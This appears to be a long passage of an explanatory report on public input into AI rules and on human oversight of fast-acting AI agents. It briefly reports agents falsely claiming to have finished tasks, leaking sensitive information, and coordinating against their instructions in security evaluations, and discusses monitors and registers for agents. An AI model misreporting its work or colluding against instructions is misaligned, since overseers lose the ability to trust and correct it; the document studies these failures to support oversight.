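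The organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office had drawn at random. They received completed questionnaires from 734 people, 177 of whom were willing and able to give up two weekends. The organisers drew 40 of these volunteers by weighted lot, adjusting each person's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views. When someone dropped out, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way.

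On the first day, the participants agreed on discussion rules, heard an introduction to AI from an EPFL professor and talked with two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they questioned more experts and sorted their concerns into eight clusters, which they cut to five on the third day. On the last day, they drafted proposals in groups, then debated and voted on them together while the organisers edited the text on a large screen.

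The 20 proposals included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In their preamble, the participants said they did not want AI to make decisions in their place and asked for limits on its power to decide autonomously. They did not say which decisions should stay with people, so an official applying that principle to benefit claims would still have to work out which decisions to reserve for people.

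In the last stage of a mini-public, officials respond to its recommendations. A parliament or ministry that commissions a mini-public can promise in advance to answer every recommendation. The Swiss participants had no such promise. The organisers agreed to circulate the proposals and explore how later debates could use them, but no public body has to accept a proposal or explain why it refuses.

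### Letting the public write a model's rules

AI companies have tried shorter and cheaper methods. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles used to train a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own.

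The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275 statements. They selected those with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, then merged similar ideas and reworded them as instructions. They then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's.

To measure how broadly a statement was supported, they used software that sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second. The cut-off was 0.723. A statement with 95% agreement in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 and fail, even if the first group were twice as large, so that 87% of all participants agreed.

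*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly fair because a bare majority was not enough. But the formula protects only the groups that the software detects. If 2% of participants were blind and spread across both groups, they could all object to a statement without much effect on its score. The participants did approve a principle about accessibility for disabled people, which Anthropic's constitution lacked, but the formula did not guarantee that they would.

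About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution placed more weight on objectivity. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although people often disagree most about those conflicts.

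According to Ovadya and colleagues, the public's constitution shaped a research model, and Anthropic used one clause from that constitution to train a model it released. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution. The political theorist Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it with advice from the model and some outside experts, but not from the public.

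OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise on the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed 5 to 20 prompts each, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their ranking. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

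Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest. In the review, it weighed dangers that participants had no reason to consider when judging one answer at a time, such as people exploiting a permissive rule to carry out mass political manipulation.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. Participants never read the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had earlier training on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they meant. *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control". Collective alignment is a useful source of complaints about the rules, but OpenAI still controls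 the rules.

Neither company's exercise involved much deliberation. Participants in the Anthropic experiment could vote on one another's statements but not discuss them, and those in OpenAI's worked alone.

### The Habermas Machine

Discussion is expensive, partly because it needs a skilled mediator. Google DeepMind built an AI system to do part of the mediator's job and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people reach understanding through reasoned argument. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK.

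Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many statements for the group, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the top-ranked statements. The members ranked these, wrote criticisms of the winner, received revised versions and voted again. A round on one question took about 15 minutes.

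*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The groups were also less divided afterwards. DeepMind's researchers found that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minority views too much weight (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, 2026).

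The researchers repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the UK population, in what they called a virtual citizens' assembly. It was much less extensive than the Swiss one. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), it had three one-hour sessions on nine questions, with no fact-finding or expert testimony.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to go on disagreeing. Seeking consensus would also cause a practical problem in the benefits office. Almost everyone would endorse the statement "The city should prevent fraud and treat claimants fairly", but it would not help the council choose between the two thresholds. The council would need to know how many residents would accept 510 more honest people being treated as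 suspects, and why the others would not.

### Four degrees of influence

The effect of a public deliberation, however good the discussion, depends on what the authority must do with the result. In a consultation, the authority hears the advice and can then act as it chooses. If it is required to respond, it can still reject recommendations, but it must publicly give reasons for each rejection. If citizens have agenda-setting power, they can put a proposal before a parliament or the voters. A binding decision takes effect without anyone else's approval.

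| Exercise | Who took part | Degree of influence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Consultation | A research model, and one clause in a released model |
| Habermas Machine, 2023 | 5,734 people in the UK | None; it tested a method | Published research |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Consultation | Some changes after internal review |
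| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40 residents | Consultation | 20 published proposals |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Any resident who chose to | Consultation | A report that will "help guide" state policy |
| Irish assembly on abortion, 2010s | 99 citizens | Agenda-setting | Voters approved the recommendations |
| US data-centre measures, November 2026 | Local voters | Binding in 32 cases, advisory in 9 | Bans, moratoriums and refused permissions |

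In Engaged California, the state's online programme for public input, residents most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The Irish assembly, which was not about AI, shows what a mini-public can achieve when its recommendations can go to a vote. Its recommendations broke a long political deadlock, and about 66% of voters approved them (Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*).

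None of these exercises on AI produced advice that the sponsor had to respond to. Ovadya and colleagues, who use a finer scale of six levels, describe two ways Anthropic could have gone further. It could have decided in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it might reject them. The result would then have taken effect unless Anthropic rejected it on those grounds. Alternatively, Anthropic could have committed to adopting the result, which would have made the same process binding.

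A company can bind itself in this way. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, although its opinions on general policy are only advice. Unlike the board, Meta's Community Forums were meant to represent the public, but they can only advise.

### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 40 results in favour of limits. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Elsewhere, voters approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and in Wilmington, Ohio, they refused to rezone four areas of land for industrial use. Nine of the 41 measures, including all seven in Illinois, were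 only advisory.

One of the measures resembles a high level on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, where a set condition automatically triggers a binding process. According to Bonatesta, Grove City, Ohio, will have to hold a vote on any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over half a million gallons of water a day. The council cannot skip the vote even if it considers a project uncontroversial.

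These votes gave residents far more power than any of the deliberative exercises on AI, but nobody had to study or discuss the issue before voting. Voters could inform themselves, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports reasonable worries about water, electricity, noise and land. However, they could only vote yes or no, with no chance to work out which conditions would make a project acceptable.

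It is hard to know whether deliberation would have changed the results. The Swiss participants viewed AI significantly more favourably, in the statistical sense, after four days of deliberation. But the study had no comparison group, and people who volunteer for four days of discussion may be unusually open to persuasion. A town could find out by convening a mini-public before its next vote and sending every household the arguments on both sides.

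The votes also bind only the places that held them. A company refused in one town can build in another, where people may be poorer or less organised. A ban on a building also does not affect what the company's models do, so an AI system can still reject a loan application from a resident of a town with a ban.

### Why contestability matters

Someone in authority usually arranges deliberation and voting. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people also need ways to challenge a company's decisions without waiting for an invitation. Companies promise to serve the public interest, but people disagree about what that is, and it changes as new uses and harms appear. An orderly search for consensus can hide that some people were absent or had given up. The possibility of a challenge gives companies a reason to keep responding after the consultation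 has ended.

They identify three conditions. People must be able to organise so that they can recognise a shared problem and pool money and skills. Powers must be separate so that the company does not judge complaints about itself. People also need independent information about what the company is doing.

OpenAI's exercise met none of these conditions. Participants worked individually and saw only prompts and answers that the company had chosen, and its staff decided which proposals to accept. The research was not meant to give people a way to challenge the company, so these are not faults in it, but they show why public input cannot replace a means of challenge.

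Opponents of data centres did better on the first two conditions. In several towns, campaigners used the initiative, an American procedure that lets citizens propose a measure, and the developers did not count the votes. Chatbot users, by contrast, are spread across the world and rarely know who else has the same complaint. Cohen and Suzor discuss remedies such as collective bargaining and legal action over data, governance structures that divide power inside companies, and audits. With such remedies, a disability group that found a model's answers unusable could collect evidence from its members and take it to a body that can compel a reply.

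*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that advocates of democratic AI have focused too narrowly on deliberation and selection by lot, and suggests that the profit model helps explain why companies have put so little of this into practice. A company has more to lose from an organised group that can take it to court than from publishing the results of a weekend discussion.

### Participation for show

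Critics of participation often say that companies use it to look accountable while changing nothing, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never led to anything close to what the company's reach could support. Anthropic's return to an internally written constitution also supports the criticism.

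OpenAI did change its Model Spec in 2025, however, so not every exercise has been empty. A sponsor could help show that its exercise is not empty by publishing, before it starts, which decision is open, what would make it reject a proposal, and when it will reply. Anyone could then count how many proposals it accepted and see whether it accepted only those that required it to give up nothing.

A sponsor can also protect itself by choosing the question. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners that suggest companies prefer quick consultations on narrow topics to public involvement in early decisions about what to build. A benefits office might likewise ask residents how to word the letters to flagged claimants, but not whether to use the software.

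Even a well-meaning sponsor can influence the result. EPFL's AI centre ran the Swiss assembly and supplied its first expert, and one of the 20 proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example. The participants may have thought such funding was a good use of money. They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject cannot easily tell which arguments have been left out. The organisers could have let critics of AI research choose some of the speakers.

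Another remedy is a sponsor with less at stake. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a global citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development, independent of companies and national governments. They argue that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government. The assembly could be more credible to all sides, but its funders might gain some of the influence that the design is meant to exclude.

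### Who takes part, and what do they know?

The Swiss figures show how self-selection can make a random draw less random. Of all 734 respondents, 11.2% placed themselves on the political right. That share fell to 6.8% among those willing to attend, and the weighted lot raised it only to 8.1% in the final assembly. The lot had a larger effect on education. People with a university-level education made up 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers, but 37.5% of the assembly.

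Weighting cannot correct for what the organisers did not measure, such as an unusual interest in AI. A small group will also often miss the people whose experience matters most. If one resident in 100 has faced a false accusation of benefit fraud, a random group of 40 will include none of them about two-thirds of the time (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%). The city could reserve seats for such people or, if it wanted to keep the selection fully random, invite them as witnesses.

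Online exercises reach more people but also leave some out. Anthropic's researchers excluded anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. OpenAI required participants to read English. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI helped to run, especially if they already distrusted AI. A consultation run by a chatbot could therefore miss many of the people with the strongest objections.

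Citizens' lack of expertise is a smaller problem if they are given the right task. *The urban right to AI* (2026) answers the expertise objection by arguing that residents should have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts work out the technical details within those limits. The results of Collective Constitutional AI modestly support this, since using ordinary people's principles did not make the model worse at mathematics or language.

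More preparation would help citizens answer harder questions. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative citizens who would spend three months learning about AI before a two-year term. They would choose three AI constitutions from a pool of drafts but would not write any. Experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, so the council would also need other sources.

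### Is deliberation too slow?

Public consultation can take far longer than building an AI model. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States reformed the formula that allocates donated kidneys. Patients and doctors praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

The Swiss assembly needed only four days of meetings, and its report appeared three months later. A standing body could respond even faster because it would not have to recruit and train members for each question. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly for the UK.

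Landemore proposes a process that works at three speeds. AI systems would first consult people around the world and draft a set of principles within months. People would then correct the draft through online discussions, and local, national and global assemblies would eventually ratify or replace it. She concedes that the fast stage has serious weaknesses. A few companies control the models, and an investigation by *The Economist* found that the models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared.

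Faster software also doesn't much reduce participants' work. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that they must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. Deliberation is best suited to rules that will last for a year or more, such as the conditions for a release, and it has to happen before the release becomes urgent.

### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing" AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the aim as well as the methods. He opposes the demand that more people take a direct part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. His objection is to wider participation in governance, which *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes from wider access to AI tools, to their development and to the profits.

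According to *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, he thinks that the call for it rests on weak grounds, that participation takes time, money and effort, and that the task should be left to existing political institutions. The city in the benefits example already has an elected council. If 40 residents chosen by lot could overrule it, people who had voted for the council might fairly ask who gave those residents that right, and would be unable to vote them out. The burden of taking part also falls unevenly, because a retired teacher can spare two weekends more easily than a single parent with two jobs.

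Supporters of participation accept part of this. *Power to the People? (2022)* says that some decisions belong with democratic institutions and laws. Ovadya and colleagues consider government action crucial but insufficient, because companies move faster than legislators and operate across borders. That is a reason for companies to seek public input while the law catches up, but it does not show that a company's panel has the same authority as a parliament.

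Himmelreich's objection is strongest against company panels used in place of legislation and against randomly chosen groups with the final say. It is much weaker when an elected body asks for advice but makes the decision itself. In June 2026, a committee of the Irish parliament recommended a citizens' assembly on AI and other digital technology (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). If the government agrees, it could pay for childcare and lost wages so that the single parent can attend. Parliament could promise to debate every recommendation by a fixed date, and voters could then hold their representatives responsible for any recommendations they rejected.

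## How can people control AI agents that act too fast to review?

Councils and citizens set rules for AI in advance because they cannot meet to discuss every decision. People who use AI agents have even less time to review decisions, because an agent plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little supervision and may finish before anyone looks at its work.

Suppose the benefits office has an agent that requests missing documents. It reads incomplete claims, writes to claimants, reads their replies and decides what to do next, taking 600 actions a day. An official who spent a minute approving each action would need ten hours a day, and the office would gain little from the agent. If the official read only a monthly summary, some claimants might miss their rent before the official noticed a mistake.

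People also stop paying attention to what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic found that letting the agent work with fewer interruptions was at least as good as manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic benefits when customers use its agent for longer, but the finding fits Green's evidence on human reviewers.

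*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after doing something irreversible only notifies people and doesn't give them control.

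### The secretary agent

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose "anticipatory oversight", in which much of the oversight happens before the agent acts. The person who delegates the task, called the principal, writes down the conditions under which the agent may work. The agent acts within them, and the principal later inspects the results and revises the conditions.

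Their main example is the head of a research group who uses an agent to manage her professional correspondence. It drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention, handling dozens of items an hour.

Over a week, the agent turns down many students who ask for supervision. Each refusal has a good explanation, because students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have taken the available times. But the head of the group is committed to mentoring and would never have approved the overall pattern.

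Suppose an agent receives 100 requests, 20 of them from students, and declines 12 from students and 16 from other people. A reviewer who read the refusals one by one would find nothing wrong, and a total of 28 might seem reasonable for a busy week. She would see the problem only if she compared the refusal rate for students, 60%, with the 20% rate for everyone else. To do that, she must already have thought of students as a group that matters.

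Baum and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing proximal from distal reasons. Proximal reasons are narrow and close to a particular action, as when an agent declines a meeting because the time is taken. Distal reasons are broader and more remote from any one action, and include plans, values and job commitments such as mentoring students. A self-driving car might brake and change lanes perfectly for proximal reasons while ignoring its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Meaningful human control requires the agent to track distal reasons too.

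A human secretary would learn many of these reasons from training, colleagues and conversation. The head of the group could ask whether the secretary understood why students mattered, and correct any misunderstanding. Baum and colleagues argue that none of this works reliably with an AI agent, so the person it works for has to state the reasons explicitly.

### What the principal writes down

They call the resulting document a normative agenda. It contains four kinds of material, illustrated here for the secretary agent and the benefits office agent.

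| Part of the agenda | Secretary agent | Benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep correspondence moving | Complete claims so that people get paid |
| Limits of authority | May decline meetings, but may not send out unpublished manuscripts | May request documents, but may not close a claim |
| Values and other considerations | Mentoring, confidentiality and the group's reputation | Some people cannot reply quickly, and silence is not evidence of fraud |
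| Escalation conditions | Ask before declining a third student in a week | Stop and call an official if over 5% of the day's letters are undeliverable |

The escalation conditions let the principal choose beforehand when a person gets involved again. Under the rule in the table, the head of the group would hear about the students after two refusals instead of twelve.

An agenda has to give the agent reasons to weigh against one another, not only fixed rules, because nobody could list every exception to the rules. For example, the agent may normally decline unexpected requests from the media, but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Many of these reasons come from the principal's roles. Her institution's confidentiality rules, for instance, bind her before she writes the agenda. Her roles can also conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder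 expects a report, and the agent will decide which comes first if she doesn't.

The agenda also needs technical mechanisms to put it into effect, because on its own it is only a statement of what the principal wants. Developers can train the agent to respond to the principal's reasons, build in limits on the tools it can use, and add external barriers and monitors that return control to a person.

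At the end of each week, the head of the group looks for patterns in what the agent did. She might discover a commitment she had never thought to write down, or a conflict she had left the agent to resolve. Students and collaborators can also object to the agent's choices. She then revises the agenda for the next week.

For this to work, the system must do three things. It must represent reasons and their exceptions, not just a flat list of rules. It must keep records that a person can read, since a million machine-readable justifications would be no use to her. And it must apply her revisions promptly, without retraining the whole model each time.

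### Strict moral answerability

Suppose the secretary agent sends a confidential draft to the wrong person. The head of the group neither chose to send the message nor foresaw it. If people were responsible only for the particular acts they controlled or foresaw, nobody might be responsible for this one.

Baum and colleagues avoid this result with strict moral answerability, a concept from Kiener's earlier work. A person is strictly answerable if they owe others an explanation for a harm their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. "Strict" means the same as in criminal law, where some offences require no intention, recklessness or negligence.

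Someone can be answerable for what an agent did without being to blame for it. The head of the group might justify what happened by showing that the agenda was adequate and the agent acted properly. Or she might offer an excuse by admitting that the agenda had a gap but showing that she could not reasonably have known about it. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The collaborator whose draft leaked is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent sent it.

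The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm if they had no chance at the time to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that they may have had an earlier chance to take precautions. The head of the group had one when she wrote the agenda and each time she revised it. This reply is convincing for familiar types of harm, such as a leaked draft, but less convincing for a type that nobody had imagined, because she could not have taken precautions against it.

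### Four ways for anticipatory oversight to fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, which helps an injured person to work out who owes an explanation.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The principal writes an incomplete or unsuitable agenda | She forgets to mention students | The principal |
| Translation | The system does not put the agenda into a form the agent can use | Her reasons for mentoring become a rule to accept every student | The provider |
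| Compliance | The agent does not follow the agenda | It sends out a manuscript despite the ban | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the agent's work with the agenda | She never looks at refusals by group | The principal, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

Sometimes harm occurs without any of these failures, and the principal still has to answer for it. More than one party may be answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues argue that one party's greater responsibility does not reduce the responsibility of the others. The head of the group and the provider can each owe the collaborator a full explanation.

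For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about the agents they used. The developers did much of their oversight before an agent started. They listed files it must not delete, drafted plans with it and divided large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched the agent while it worked.

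This is close to anticipatory oversight, but the developers found it hard to know how much detail an agent needed. One had to use an agent that another team had set up, and could not choose the model. After an agent had finished, many developers treated its plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests. One reviewed every line of a feature, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it, though they had not known the programming language a month earlier.

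Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks. An agent's work is presumably harder to inspect after a longer task, and harder still for an official who can't read code.

Compliance failures are also well documented. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tried to make working agents fail and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents disclosed sensitive information, and others reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

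Baum and colleagues conclude that if a high-risk agent can't meet their three requirements, people should postpone using it. They think the evidence suggests that current systems don't fully meet these requirements. Their conclusion would rule out an agent that stopped benefit payments by itself, but perhaps not one that only sent reminders.

### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Suppose two principals write equally careful agendas, but one encounters a case that neither foresaw, and her agent causes harm. Philosophers call this moral luck, because how we judge people seems to depend on things they couldn't control. A critic could say that anticipatory oversight turns bad luck into a fault, since it is easy to call the unlucky principal's agenda inadequate once the harm has occurred.

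Baum and colleagues reply that her role makes her answerable for her agent's conduct regardless of luck. Luck can affect whether she has a good justification or excuse, but a gap she could not reasonably have noticed is still an excuse. They concede that their proposal redistributes moral luck rather than removing it. Whoever judges her would also need to avoid hindsight, and it would help to have a dated copy of the agenda and a note of what she knew when she wrote it.

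The other objection is that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. An organisation could fill in all the documents and satisfy a regulator without affecting what its agent does. Baum and colleagues admit that their requirements don't prevent this illusion, but answer that they make it easier to recognise. A genuine agenda contains reasons, not just boxes to tick, and a genuine inspection covers patterns across many actions. The principal also remains answerable however much paperwork she has completed.

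The benefits office could test the agenda more directly by copying the agent into a closed test environment, changing one line of the agenda and seeing whether the agent behaved differently. If an instruction to give refugees more time to reply made no difference, the agenda would not be controlling the agent.

Anticipatory oversight also takes time, because someone has to inspect patterns and revise the agenda every week. Baum and colleagues expect the arrangement to fail if an organisation treats this time as optional. Their account of responsibility covers a single person as principal, and they say it needs more work before it can apply to an institution. A benefits office would therefore have to decide which person corresponds to the head of the research group.

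### A register of agents

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording that person in a register. They observe that an agent stores an instruction but not its purpose, and can keep following the instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, and only one in five had a process for retiring agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so they treat the figures as rough.

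Every agent would have an entry with four items. For the benefits agent, these might be:

- **Owner:** the head of claims, by name.
- **Purpose:** "Ask claimants for missing documents so that we can pay them."
- **Permissions:** read incomplete claims and send up to 40 letters a day, but nothing else.
- **Expiry date:** 31 March 2027, when the agent stops unless someone renews it.

The owner writes down the agent's purpose, and the agent gets only the permissions that purpose requires. A separate system logs the agent's actions, because an agent that keeps its own log could leave out its mistakes. This arrangement resembles a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited authority in writing and can be revoked. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes similar principles of minimal permissions, traceable identity and auditability.

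The expiry date makes somebody notice the agent again. If the head of claims leaves in January, a successor has until the end of March to decide whether the office still needs the agent. But stopping it suddenly could hurt claimants waiting for a letter, so the office should warn the owner a few weeks ahead and keep a backup ready. The successor should inspect the agent's recent work before renewing it, or renewal could become another request that people approve without reading.

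A register helps less when harm can occur in seconds. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that letting a system act faster than people can respond is itself a decision to give up control. They would treat it like any other irreversible decision and not let the system run unless two people agreed beforehand.

### When agents work together

Suppose the benefits office adds an agent that reads replies and another that schedules payments. The original agent writes to a claimant, the reading agent mistakes her reply for a withdrawal, and the scheduling agent cancels her payment. Each agent could have its own owner and stay within its permissions, yet nobody may have checked what the three do together. The Singapore Consensus assigns that check to whoever operates the software that co-ordinates the agents.

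Agents may also work together in ways that nobody planned. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that agents in OpenAI's security evaluations co-ordinated against their instructions in 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, about two months passed between the first signs and recognition of their significance.

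Baum and colleagues leave groups of agents to later work, but *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) starts with them. Törnberg argues that aligning each agent is not enough, because the rules for how agents interact can change what the agents achieve and whose purposes they serve. Törnberg offers seven principles and illustrates them with a scientific journal in which AI agents are the authors, reviewers and editors.

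| Principle | A rule for the journal | The trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Those who submit papers must also supply reviews | Agents may write superficial reviews or collude |
| Accountable authority, open to challenge | Editors earn their powers through good decisions, and authors can appeal | Editors may chase good ratings, and established ones may keep the power |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a result is sound separately from whether it is important | Separate functions are harder to co-ordinate |
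| Independent perspectives | Reviewers use different models and record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's | Agents share less information that might be useful |
| Criticism and correction | The journal rewards replications and challenges, and revises its record | Agents may raise pointless or self-serving challenges |
| Human direction with delegated autonomy | People set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods | Agents may pursue measurable progress and miss unexpected discoveries |
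| Learning and adaptation | People compare rules and revise them | Rules that work separately may fail in combination |

Under the rule on reciprocal contributions, an agent's operator (the person or organisation that runs it) earns credits by supplying adequate reviews and spends them on submissions. If every paper needs three reviews, an operator whose agents submit 1,000 papers must supply the journal with 3,000 reviews. Human scientists have traditionally reviewed partly out of professional duty and concern for their reputation. Those motives are unreliable for agents, which people can copy, replace or run under a new identity, so Törnberg makes the operator accountable.

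Independence is also harder to secure. If *n* agents estimate the same quantity and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is about as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent agents. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. An editor who saw 100 similar verdicts might feel certain when the evidence was hardly better than a pair of independent reviews.

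The sixth principle resembles anticipatory oversight for a whole population of agents, since people set the purposes and decide which risks are acceptable before the agents choose how to proceed. Törnberg adds that these people must answer to those affected by their decisions. In the benefits office, claimants would need a way to challenge the goals the city gave its agents, as well as the agents' mistakes.

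### Experiments with matched populations

Törnberg's seven principles are hypotheses taken from human institutions and from research on how groups produce knowledge. They may not work for AI agents, which could respond to incentives differently than people do, so Törnberg proposes testing them.

Societies with different rules also differ in their people, wealth and history, so it is hard to tell what effect a rule had. With AI agents, researchers can set up populations with the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. Agents in one population might have to review papers before submitting their own, while agents in the other could choose whether to review. Researchers could plant known errors in the papers and count how many each population finds.

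To study how rules interact, researchers could set up four populations of agents, one for each combination of compulsory or voluntary reviewing with independent or shared verdicts. Compulsory reviewing might improve accuracy when reviewers work independently, but encourage copying when they can see one another's verdicts. Researchers would also try to exploit each set of rules and look for informal habits that the agents developed.

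Törnberg proposes measuring what a population of AI agents can achieve separately from whether it respects human goals and limits. A single combined score could hide that a population was evading its rules while making more discoveries. Experiments of this kind can't show whether the human goals were legitimate.

Törnberg has also built MoltJournal, a nonprofit journal for AI agents. The journal applies five of the principles and publishes a log of activities and decisions. The paper presents it as an illustration and does not compare different rules. Törnberg designed and runs the journal, so somebody else should evaluate it.

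In an experiment described in *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing the rules altered what groups of agents did, even though their identities, preferences and instructions about payoffs stayed the same. This gives some support to Törnberg's general approach but does not show that any of the seven principles is correct.

Other researchers have designed more specific tests. *AgentCity* (2026) sets out an experiment in which agents share limited resources and can write their own rules. It assesses the results using Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses eight models to compare communities that can make laws with communities that can only talk. A community succeeds if it lasts to the end of the game without losing any member to poverty. Each main condition has only five runs, so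 results for a single model would be weak evidence. Even if all five matched pairs differed in the same direction, chance would produce this one time in 16.

Researchers also disagree about which parts of human institutions to copy. People often follow norms without any formal penalty, but *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that agents may override a norm when it conflicts with a goal, and so relies only on rules with formal sanctions. If DeBardeleben is right that an agent has nothing to lose, these sanctions would have to restrict what it can do, for example by cutting off the benefits agent's access to the mailing system.

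## Can AI help to govern AI without people losing control?

An organisation that can't keep up with its AI agents may use another AI system to check them. Regulators have the same reason to use AI to check the companies they supervise. This could make supervision far more thorough, but people would then have to control the AI supervisor as well.

### Why regulators and companies would delegate

One reason to use AI in governing AI is the volume of work. From December 2027, providers of many high-risk AI systems will have to assess whether their systems comply with the EU's AI Act before selling them there. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that an assessment takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500. If a regulator received 4,000 safety reports a year and spent two and a half days checking each one, it would need 10,000 working days, or about 45 full-time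 staff. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* notes that companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data, and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account.

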